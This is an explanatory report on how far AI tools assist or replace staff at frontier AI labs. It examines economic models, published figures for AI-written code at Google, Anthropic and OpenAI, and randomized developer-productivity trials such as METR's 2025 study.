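# Do AI Tools Assist or Replace the Engineers and Researchers at Frontier AI Labs?

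## What it means for AI to assist or replace lab staff

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their engineers and researchers now delegate a large part of their work to the models they build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading companies delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding, which was not yet the case a year earlier. Whether the models assist or replace these people depends partly on whether one counts tasks, individual jobs or total staff. AI can take over a task without eliminating anyone's job, and it can eliminate some jobs even while the company's total staff grows.

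### How the work divides

Research at a lab is a cycle of picking a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, and using the results to pick the next question. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs about this work. They said that planning and choosing hypotheses was vital but quick, and that coding and debugging took most of their time. One of them had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation a model needs by having it relate each piece of text to only some of the others. The interviews predate capable coding agents, so how researchers divide their time has surely changed since.

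Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but it is harder at scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers then have to spread the job over many machines, watch for signs of failure and sometimes step in by rule of thumb. Labs also don't have enough computing power to test every idea, so part of the work is deciding which experiments to run. Staff also review each other's new code for errors before it joins the shared codebase.

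"Research" is therefore too broad a term for assessing what AI can do. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, divides AI R&D into six categories and more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The category for running things, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping the service to customers stable. A model might be good at monitoring training runs but bad at maintaining clusters.

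Job titles correspond only loosely to the loop. Software engineers build products, internal tools and infrastructure. Performance engineers make very large systems run faster and fail less often. Anthropic's advert for a *Performance Engineer*, which offers a salary of $350,000 to $850,000, lists sample projects such as writing GPU kernels (small programs that run directly on AI chips) and tracing sudden network delays. Research engineers build and run experiments, and one Google DeepMind advert describes them working with research scientists to turn research into robust experiments. Research scientists are traditionally responsible for choosing the question and interpreting the answer.

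The boundary between engineering and research is blurry. Anthropic advertises *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* as a single job, with duties ranging from improving throughput to keeping the computing cluster reliable. Its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, tells applicants that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering." An older version, *Join the team*, adds that both have the title Member of Technical Staff. Anyone forecasting that AI will take over engineering but not research therefore has to specify which parts of these combined jobs count as engineering.

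Juniors typically get the simpler and better-specified work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which is about junior employees in general, lists retrieving information, drafting, basic analysis and simple coding. By contrast, an Anthropic advert for an engineer to build research tools asks for at least five years' experience, and the duties include owning whole product areas, contributing to technical strategy and mentoring others. Seniors still code, and Owen's interviewees kept doing a great deal of engineering as they took on planning and management. But more senior staff get vaguer problems, so they need more research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at judging what the results mean.

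### Agents, uplift, complements and substitutes

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, where programmers type commands. For a single task, there are degrees between assisting a person and replacing them. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI assists while the person leads the work. At 3, it does large parts of the task, and the person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it admits is quite subjective.

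Uplift is how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it. An engineer who needs two hours for what used to take four has an uplift of two. Uplift doesn't measure whether the lab wants more or fewer such engineers. AI is a complement to a kind of worker when cheaper or better AI raises demand for that worker, and a substitute when it lowers demand.

People use "assist" and "replace" loosely, but AI can do both to the same workers. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, AI makes each junior worker much more productive, so their firm needs fewer of them for the same output. AI complements these juniors individually, but it is a substitute for them when judged by demand for their labor.

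Much turns on how badly the AI's output needs a human contribution. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) treats output Y as a combination of technology, A, and human skill, H. In the standard form that economists use for this,

Y = (αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on technology and ρ sets how easily one input stands in for the other. The paper takes ρ = −1, which makes them hard to swap. Give both equal weight and start each at 1, so that output is also 1. Doubling A then raises output to 1.33, and no amount of further AI can lift it past 2, because the human part has become the bottleneck. A little extra human skill is meanwhile worth 78% more than before. Now set ρ = 1, so that the two are perfectly interchangeable. Doubling A gives 1.5, there is no ceiling, and human skill is worth exactly what it was.

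### Tasks, jobs and headcount

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides work into steps that a firm can leave to people, augment with AI or automate fully. Consecutive automated steps form a chain. Handing work back and forth between people and agents takes time, so a lab may give an agent a step that a person does better because agents already do the steps on either side. Firms then group steps into tasks and tasks into jobs, and a cheaper chain can change how they group both.

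Losing a task to AI can make a worker more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task ruins the whole result. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends that time on the others.

In a simple example, an engineer writes an experiment's code and judges its results. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the day's output is the product of the two qualities. Half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an agent writes the code at the same quality of 0.5, the engineer can spend the whole day on judgement, and output rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. AI has then taken over an entire task and doubled the output of the engineer's day. If the agent's quality were only 0.2, output would fall to 0.2. Handing over the coding raises output only once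 the agent's quality exceeds 0.25, so adoption can come in jumps even while models improve smoothly.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task in a job, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way. Their argument holds only if some tasks are left for the engineer, and there may be none if the agent can also judge the results. Even if AI makes each engineer more valuable, labs may not employ more of them.

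### A lab with 100 engineers

Suppose a lab has 100 engineers and AI halves the labour that each new feature needs. The lab would then need only 50 engineers to build the same number of features. It would need 75 to build one and a half times as many, and 100 × ½ × 3 = 150 to build three times as many. In each case, AI doubles productivity and the agents do the same tasks. The lab needs more engineers than before only if it wants more than twice as many features, and the technology does not determine whether it will.

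Economists call the hopeful outcome the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Whether it happens depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the labour and cost per feature both halve, and the elasticity is a constant ε, a lab that had 100 engineers now needs 100 × 2^(ε − 1). Headcount stays at 100 if ε = 1, rises to 150 if ε is about 1.6, and falls to 75 if ε is about 0.6.

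The review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that models of automation often leave out demand. As households grow richer, they do not necessarily want more cars or fridges, but they are likely to want more health care. A lab's demand for experiments and features is probably more like demand for health care, at least while the labs are racing one another, though the supply of chips limits how many experiments anyone can run.

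The formula above assumes that people do the additional work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) instead simulates a labour market where AI workers compete for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, headcount would grow under the formula, but in the simulation unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points and 21.6 fewer people work. The rise in unemployment shrinks to 0.7 points only at an elasticity of 4, and to 0.3 points at 8. AI ends up with about a third of the work in each case, so the effect on people depends on whether firms grow enough to keep them too. The 150 engineers in the example are therefore an upper figure, which holds as long as agents cannot fill the new posts.

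### What would count as evidence

Counting only layoffs can miss most of the effect on employment. Of the 21.6 workers lost in that simulation, 13.0 were hires that firms never made and 8.6 were dismissals. Total headcount is not a much better guide. Chan and colleagues would read a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation, but they warn that funding cycles and changes of strategy also affect the number. They also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation. Headcount could therefore hold steady or rise while some necessary activity, such as setting the direction of research, still depends on people, even if AI later replaces them.

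*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a falling share of the company's technical hiring. The number of technical jobs there kept growing, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. AI may substitute for one group of staff and complement another at the same company, which the total number of jobs would not show.

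Pay alone is an ambiguous measure of demand for workers, because wages and employment can move in opposite directions. Joshua Gans's EIG essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains why. If AI takes over the expert part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise as wages fall. If it takes over the easy part, employment may fall while the remaining workers earn more.

How staff spend their time is another kind of evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers' hours move from writing code and designing experiments to directing agents and checking their output. A large shift would be strong evidence that AI has taken over tasks, but it would not show that the lab needs fewer people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, recalls the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early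 1980s: new automation gives people different work, some of it wholly new, rather than less work.

The best test compares output with and without people. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and the two together. If the mixed teams beat AI alone, people still contribute. If AI alone does as well, it could replace them on those tasks. How the teams divide the work also matters, since a person may lift the score by only supervising or by doing half the work. Real lab work also has vaguer goals and longer deadlines than any such test. For now, people do still contribute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

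A lab that replaces people with agents should also spend a growing share of its research budget on computing power and a shrinking share on salaries. Larger training runs would have the same effect, so interpreting the ratio requires a breakdown of how the computing power was used.

### Why the answer affects the pace of AI

If AI only assists staff, the pace of a lab's research is limited by how much work the people it can hire are able to direct and check. If AI replaces them, the lab can add researchers by running more copies of a model around the clock, as long as it has enough chips. Better models would then help build even better ones, a feedback loop that Chan and colleagues consider possible but supported by little evidence. In interviews reported in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, researchers who considered a world of abundant AI labour guessed that progress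 might be 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Even a doubling would halve the time that governments and the labs' own safety teams have to respond to each advance. Replacing staff would also leave fewer people in a lab who understand its systems well enough to notice when an agent has made a mistake.

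## How much of the labs' code AI writes, and what that figure shows

The number labs quote most often about their own automation is the AI-written share, the percentage of a company's new code credited to AI. Google put its share at a quarter in October 2024, and by May 2026 Anthropic put its own above 80%. But companies calculate the share differently, and a lab could truthfully report 90% even if its engineers were typing as much code as ever.

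### The first figures and a forecast

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave an early figure, which McKenna (2024) reported that October in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*. Pichai thought this was just the start.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) points out that people often misquote the second part, which Amodei stated only as a possibility. In the same answer, he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

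Pichai's next figures were vaguer. In April 2025 he put Google's share at "well over 30 percent", according to Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). On Lex Fridman's podcast that June, he said that around 30% of code "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is", according to a transcript excerpted on Amplenote. This is a different measure from the share of code that AI wrote. He then turned to what he called the most important metric.

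### How a company computes the share

Characters are the natural unit for autocomplete, which suggests how a line might continue as a programmer types. A company divides the characters that programmers accepted from the tool by all the characters they accepted or typed. Accepted code counts even if the programmer later deletes it. A company can also count commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save to a project's history, but then a commit that corrects one typo counts as much as one that adds a thousand lines. It can also count lines, usually those that staff have merged into the shared codebase.

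The AI-written share of the same work also depends on which lines are counted. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines in a week, of which an agent wrote 800, an engineer typed 150 and a conventional program generated 50. The AI-written share is 80%. Excluding the automatically generated lines raises it to 84%. If the count instead includes all 1,000 merged lines plus another 1,000 lines of scripts that the agent wrote, ran once and threw away, the share is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%.

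Anthropic's published figures differ in a similar way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts AI's share of the company's code at more than 80% in May 2026. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to its model, Claude. The same footnote says that Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. When The Decoder, an AI news site, covered the report, its headline said Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, but the article gave the 80% figure.

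Edited code is harder to credit. Suppose an agent drafts 100 lines, and an engineer deletes 10, rewrites 30, and merges the remaining 90. If the company credits the whole change to the agent, the AI share is 100%. If it credits only the 60 lines the engineer left unchanged, the share is 67%. The software that stores a project's history records who submitted a change but not whether a person or a model wrote each line, so the company needs another system to track that. Anthropic acknowledges that its system has gaps, and it doesn't explain in its footnote how it counts a line that Claude drafted and a person edited.

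Google's definition is even looser. In April 2026, Pichai said that 75% of new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", and an engineer can approve code after rewriting half of it. The figure also covers more than new features. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google's models handle refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and migration (moving code to a new system). Both can produce very large numbers of routine lines. Because Google's tools have changed from suggesting code to writing it, the 25% figure from 2024 and the 75% figure from 2026 may not measure quite the same thing.

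### Whether the forecast came true

When the six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025, The Information, a technology news outlet, judged that the forecast had not come true. Its reporters asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but at least one developer partly agreed. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, the part of a site or app that users interact with. He thought the share was significantly lower for backend code.

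In September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". In a later interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly.

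A little over seven months after Amodei's forecast, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argued that the forecast had not come true even at Anthropic. Based on Amodei's remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines on average, and around 90% on a minority of teams. It thought the share would be closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, but that few people would take Amodei to have meant this. Redwood's reading was fairly generous, because it judged the forecast on Anthropic alone, although Amodei had seemed to be talking about code in general. It also counted extra code that nobody would have written without AI, as long as it was the sort of code staff might write. Redwood expected the share to reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

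In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote that AI had produced 100% of his code for more than two months and that "I don't even make small edits by hand". He had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" wrote, "100%, I don't write code anymore". Nolan (2026) quotes both statements in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. Cherny also said that the share across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%", but a company spokesperson told Nolan that it was between 70% and 90%. Cherny is not a typical engineer, since he builds the tool he was describing, and roon was speaking only about his own work.

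Google announced on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) notes that Meta was aiming for similar levels by mid-year, and that some of Pichai's claims about speed are nearly impossible to fact-check. Anthropic's report, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, followed in June. It was the most precise statement so far and partly met Redwood's request for an official figure with an explanation of what it includes.

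Amodei's forecast was too early for merged code. Eight months after his deadline, the highest figure Anthropic had put in writing was "more than 80%". That doesn't rule out 90%, particularly if one excludes automatically generated lines, so Redwood's range of dates looks about right. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, so someone who believed the forecast in March 2025 would have had a better picture of Anthropic a year later than someone who dismissed it.

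The forecast was much less accurate for software as a whole. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US developers posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. The coding-tools company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, warns that the survey's figure measures something different from Google's. Even so, the wider industry seems to have been well behind the labs.

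OpenAI's main published evidence measures how much staff use its agents, not who wrote the code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stresses that every number comes from OpenAI itself. Codex is the company's agent for coding and other work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Token counts are an even worse measure of usefulness than lines of code, because an agent that tries five approaches and discards four generates tokens for all of them. All six named authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two worked on the paper as paid OpenAI contractors.

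### Ninety per cent without replacing a line

The share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether AI is adding to engineers' work or replacing it. Suppose a lab's staff wrote 1,000 lines of code a week before they had agents and still do, while the agents add 9,000. The AI-written share is 90%, though the agents haven't replaced any of the staff's code. At a second lab, the staff used to write 10,000 lines a week, but agents now write 9,000 of them. The share is again 90%. The first lab gets ten times as much code with the same staff, while the second gets the same amount as before and might decide that it needs fewer engineers.

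Telling the two apart requires a figure for total output, which Anthropic has also published. According to its report, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, would then merge 800 in 2026. If Claude's share is exactly 80%, it wrote 640 of those lines, which leaves 160. If engineers wrote all 160 themselves, they would be writing more code by hand than in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with staff saying they have stopped writing code. Much of the remainder must therefore be automatically generated code and lines that the company failed to attribute. At a share of 90%, the remainder would be 80 lines.

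Either way, Anthropic looks more like the first lab. Even if its engineers no longer write any code themselves, Claude has taken over at most the 100 lines a day each of them used to write, less than a sixth of the 640. The rest is additional code. Similarly, in an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27% of the work people did with Claude's help was tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

This calculation compares the current output of Anthropic's engineers with their past output. It can't show whether Anthropic would have hired more people to write some of the additional code if Claude had not been available.

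### Eight times as much code

The report gives two baselines for the eightfold figure, 2021–2025 in its introduction and 2024 in its main text. The difference is probably small, since output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb only in 2025. The word "typical" is more misleading. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that the figure is an average per active contributor and doesn't describe the median one. A few people running many agents could therefore account for a large part of the increase. The average also depends on who counts as active, which Anthropic defines as anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, though Kwa doubts that this matters much.

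According to Kwa's reading of the data, output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By these figures, output per person more than tripled in half a year. The rise coincided with the arrival of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had before the public did.

Some of the increase may come from AI using more lines of code to do the same work. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4 (8 ÷ 1.83), though the models have changed a great deal since that trial. Kwa argues that verbosity can't explain most of the later growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times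 the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

Other code works as intended but is hardly worth having. Kwa says people at METR now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush gives these problems more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa still thinks coding agents alone probably more than double a researcher's output, but says others at METR disagree.

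Code volume would be a poor measure of value even if AI wrote code as people do. An engineer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clear ones has improved the codebase, but adds only 200 to a count of merged lines. Volume is also rising almost everywhere. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The output of useful software is unlikely to have grown fourteenfold.

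More code can also mean more to repair. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though the company admits that they don't all agree. While Pichai was promoting the 75% figure, Google employees were sharing jokes on an internal message board about how badly AI codes and how much harder it makes their jobs, 404 Media reported. The jokes suggest that approving AI's code can take a lot of work, though they don't measure the code's quality.

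### The work that the share leaves out

The share covers only the writing of code. Someone still has to decide what to build, describe it precisely enough for an agent to act on, and judge whether the result is right. If an engineer used to spend half the day writing code and AI now writes all of it, the share is 100%, but AI has taken over half of the job.

Redwood's main objection to the metric was that nobody knows how to convert a given share of AI-written code into a gain in speed, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the share much more than useful output. Redwood also pointed out that staff at a lab have reasons to use AI besides working faster, such as testing the company's own product. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code. A reader commented on the article that this could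 be true only if Anthropic had let the quality of its merged code fall a long way, because developers at good companies are responsible for what they submit. The reader added that a gain below fourfold would be surprising. The reader assumes that the extra code is as worthwhile as the old, but code can pass review without being much needed.

The AI-written share can also understate what AI has taken over, because it doesn't count code review. At Anthropic, a version of Claude now reviews each proposed change before anyone merges it. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Even so, Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. *Codex主管Tibo*, by 龙, quotes a podcast interview in which Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, says that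 every change at OpenAI must go through an automated security check, which can block it. Sottiaux expects AI to take over checking code for errors and security flaws, and thinks people should focus on whether a change is worth making.

Anthropic accepts much of the criticism, calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But it says that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have no reason to inflate the count, and that other evidence also points to a gain. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from incremental work, such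 as scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, automating that work matters a great deal even if people still choose the direction.

This is good evidence that the extra code is worth something, but it is less helpful for judging whether AI replaces engineers. The company had long put off work like the 800 fixes, so Claude probably didn't take it from anyone, and the four years is one person's estimate. Another instance of Claude judged whether the coding sessions had succeeded. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and engineers at Google finished a complicated migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. This is plainer evidence because it measures time on a real task, but Google chose the task, and migrations suit AI unusually well.

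The share also becomes less informative as it rises. If staff keep writing 1,000 lines, agents must write 4,000 for a share of 80%, 9,000 for 90% and 19,000 for 95%. Total code doubles at each step, but the share rises by only 10 and then 5 percentage points. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai was saying the percentage had lost its relevance at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a different kind of measure, an estimate Anthropic published the month before. That 26% is far below the 80% of merged code that Claude was already writing in May. The two percentages measure different things, but the newer one is a closer measure of who is doing the job.

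## Randomized trials of developers working with AI

Counts of merged code measure what engineers produce with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe that time directly, because an engineer who has fixed a bug with an agent's help can't then fix it for the first time alone. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable because those who choose to use it may be better programmers to begin with, and most people give an agent the tasks they expect it to do well. Comparing a team before and after it adopts AI mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

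Random assignment separates the effect of AI from differences in task difficulty. If a coin toss decides whether a developer may use AI on each task, the tasks with and without AI will be about equally hard on average, so a difference in time that is too large to be chance comes from the AI. A trial can also randomize developers instead of tasks. Either way, it needs a measure that AI can't inflate, such as the hours a developer spends on a task defined before the assignment.

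Randomized trials make up a small part of the evidence. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft, notes that research on developers' productivity relies mostly on self-reports. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in the literature on coding assistants, and a typical study used five. They concluded that the evidence doesn't support any simple answer that holds in every context. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) draws on only 14 studies of productivity. Ten of them were randomized, and none came out after 2025.

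### Trials of early coding assistants

In 2023 Peng and colleagues published a trial of GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. They asked freelancers recruited through Upwork to write a basic web server. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that a basic server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on.

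Google ran a trial in 2024 with 96 of its engineers, all of whom had been at the company for at least a year. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* reports that the engineers with AI were 21% faster on a harder task, meant to be as complex as commercial work, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more of their day on code gained more from AI.

Cui and colleagues studied everyday work rather than a set task, giving Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The study included 4,867 developers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) puts the combined effect at 26% more completed tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. If so, the 26% overstates what a lab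 of experienced engineers would have gained from the same tool.

The results also varied between companies. Developers with access submitted 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for colleagues to review) a week at Microsoft, and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Cui and colleagues warn that these figures are imprecise, partly because developers didn't always stick to their assigned group. Becker and colleagues raise a more basic problem with trials of this kind, which is that a developer who splits one pull request into two doubles the count without doing more work.

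Another worry is that developers work faster with AI by writing code that takes others longer to work on later. The *Echoes of AI* trial, described in *AI coding tools and productivity*, tested this in two stages with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a small recipe app that the organisers had seeded with a bug and untidy code. AI cut the median time by 30.7%, and by 55.9% among people who already used it habitually. In the second stage, different developers extended the resulting code without AI, and the code written with AI did not take them measurably longer to extend. That is reassuring, but the app had only about 2,000 lines, and untidy code does much more damage in a system of a million lines.

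### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to study real tasks in large projects, using a measure that AI couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 developers, most with over a decade of experience, who regularly contributed to well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years and had each made about 1,500 commits.

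Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway, splitting up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they couldn't use even AI autocomplete. METR paid developers $150 an hour, and they typically recorded their screens. The finished work went through each project's usual review, and the developers reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

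They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the change in time as

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so that a negative S is a saving. The estimate was +19%, with an interval of +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, which is an uplift of about 0.84. The raw averages differed by even more, 34%, but the coin had happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. METR corrected for this with the forecasts that the developers had made before the toss.

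The lower end of that interval is close to zero, and 16 people is a small sample. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeat trials could plausibly have found that developers using AI took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, and the chance that AI slowed people down on average was 66% to 79%. So even in early 2025, with the same tools, another group of developers might have saved a lot of time.

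Becker and colleagues at METR similarly limit their result, which they say is compatible with AI saving developers a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They expected more reliable models to speed up even the developers in their trial. They had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change in these projects by themselves, though the agents left out documentation and tests. The 19% slowdown was measured among expert maintainers using the tools of early 2025, which are now many generations old.

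### Why the tools slowed them down

METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between subsets of the tasks, and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and it slowed them down most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge of them. The models' output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they often had to make major changes to what they did accept. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it wasn't helping.

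METR staff labelled what developers were doing in the recordings at intervals of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours of video for the analysis. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and were idle somewhat more often. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the model, and additional time writing prompts.

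METR also ruled out some explanations for the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor wasn't the cause, because developers who used similar editors in both conditions still slowed down by 24%. Rule-breaking was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings, and different ways of calculating the result gave similar answers. It was less clear whether lack of practice contributed. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. These comparisons rest on small subsets, and METR warns against relying on any one of them.

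Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, has written an account that makes the numbers easier to believe. Denicola has maintained jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser in about a million lines of JavaScript, since 2012. Over about a month of weekends, Denicola completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. With AI allowed, finding out why a test was slow took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of the forecast 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour. Some forecasts for tasks without AI were also bad, so neither example is strong evidence by itself.

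The agent's main failing was that it couldn't match the existing code, even the conventions in neighbouring files, so Denicola had to keep checking its work and rewriting the prompt. After enough of this it would produce three or four good tests in a row, and then go wrong again. Gemini kept trying to add a constant that doesn't exist in the web's standards, and produced long arguments for it when challenged. Without AI, Denicola simply wrote code for a familiar project, knowing that the screen recording left no room for distraction.

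### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. The experts METR consulted made even less accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists, some of whom worked at frontier labs, predicted 38%.

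The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which they never saw because they did each task only once.

Enjoyment may explain part of the mistake. Denicola found that getting the agent to do repetitive work was like a game, and more fun than writing nearly identical tests by hand, but doubts it was any faster. Some other developers told METR that working with AI took less effort. If that lets a tired engineer work longer, the lab benefits, though measurements of time per task won't show it.

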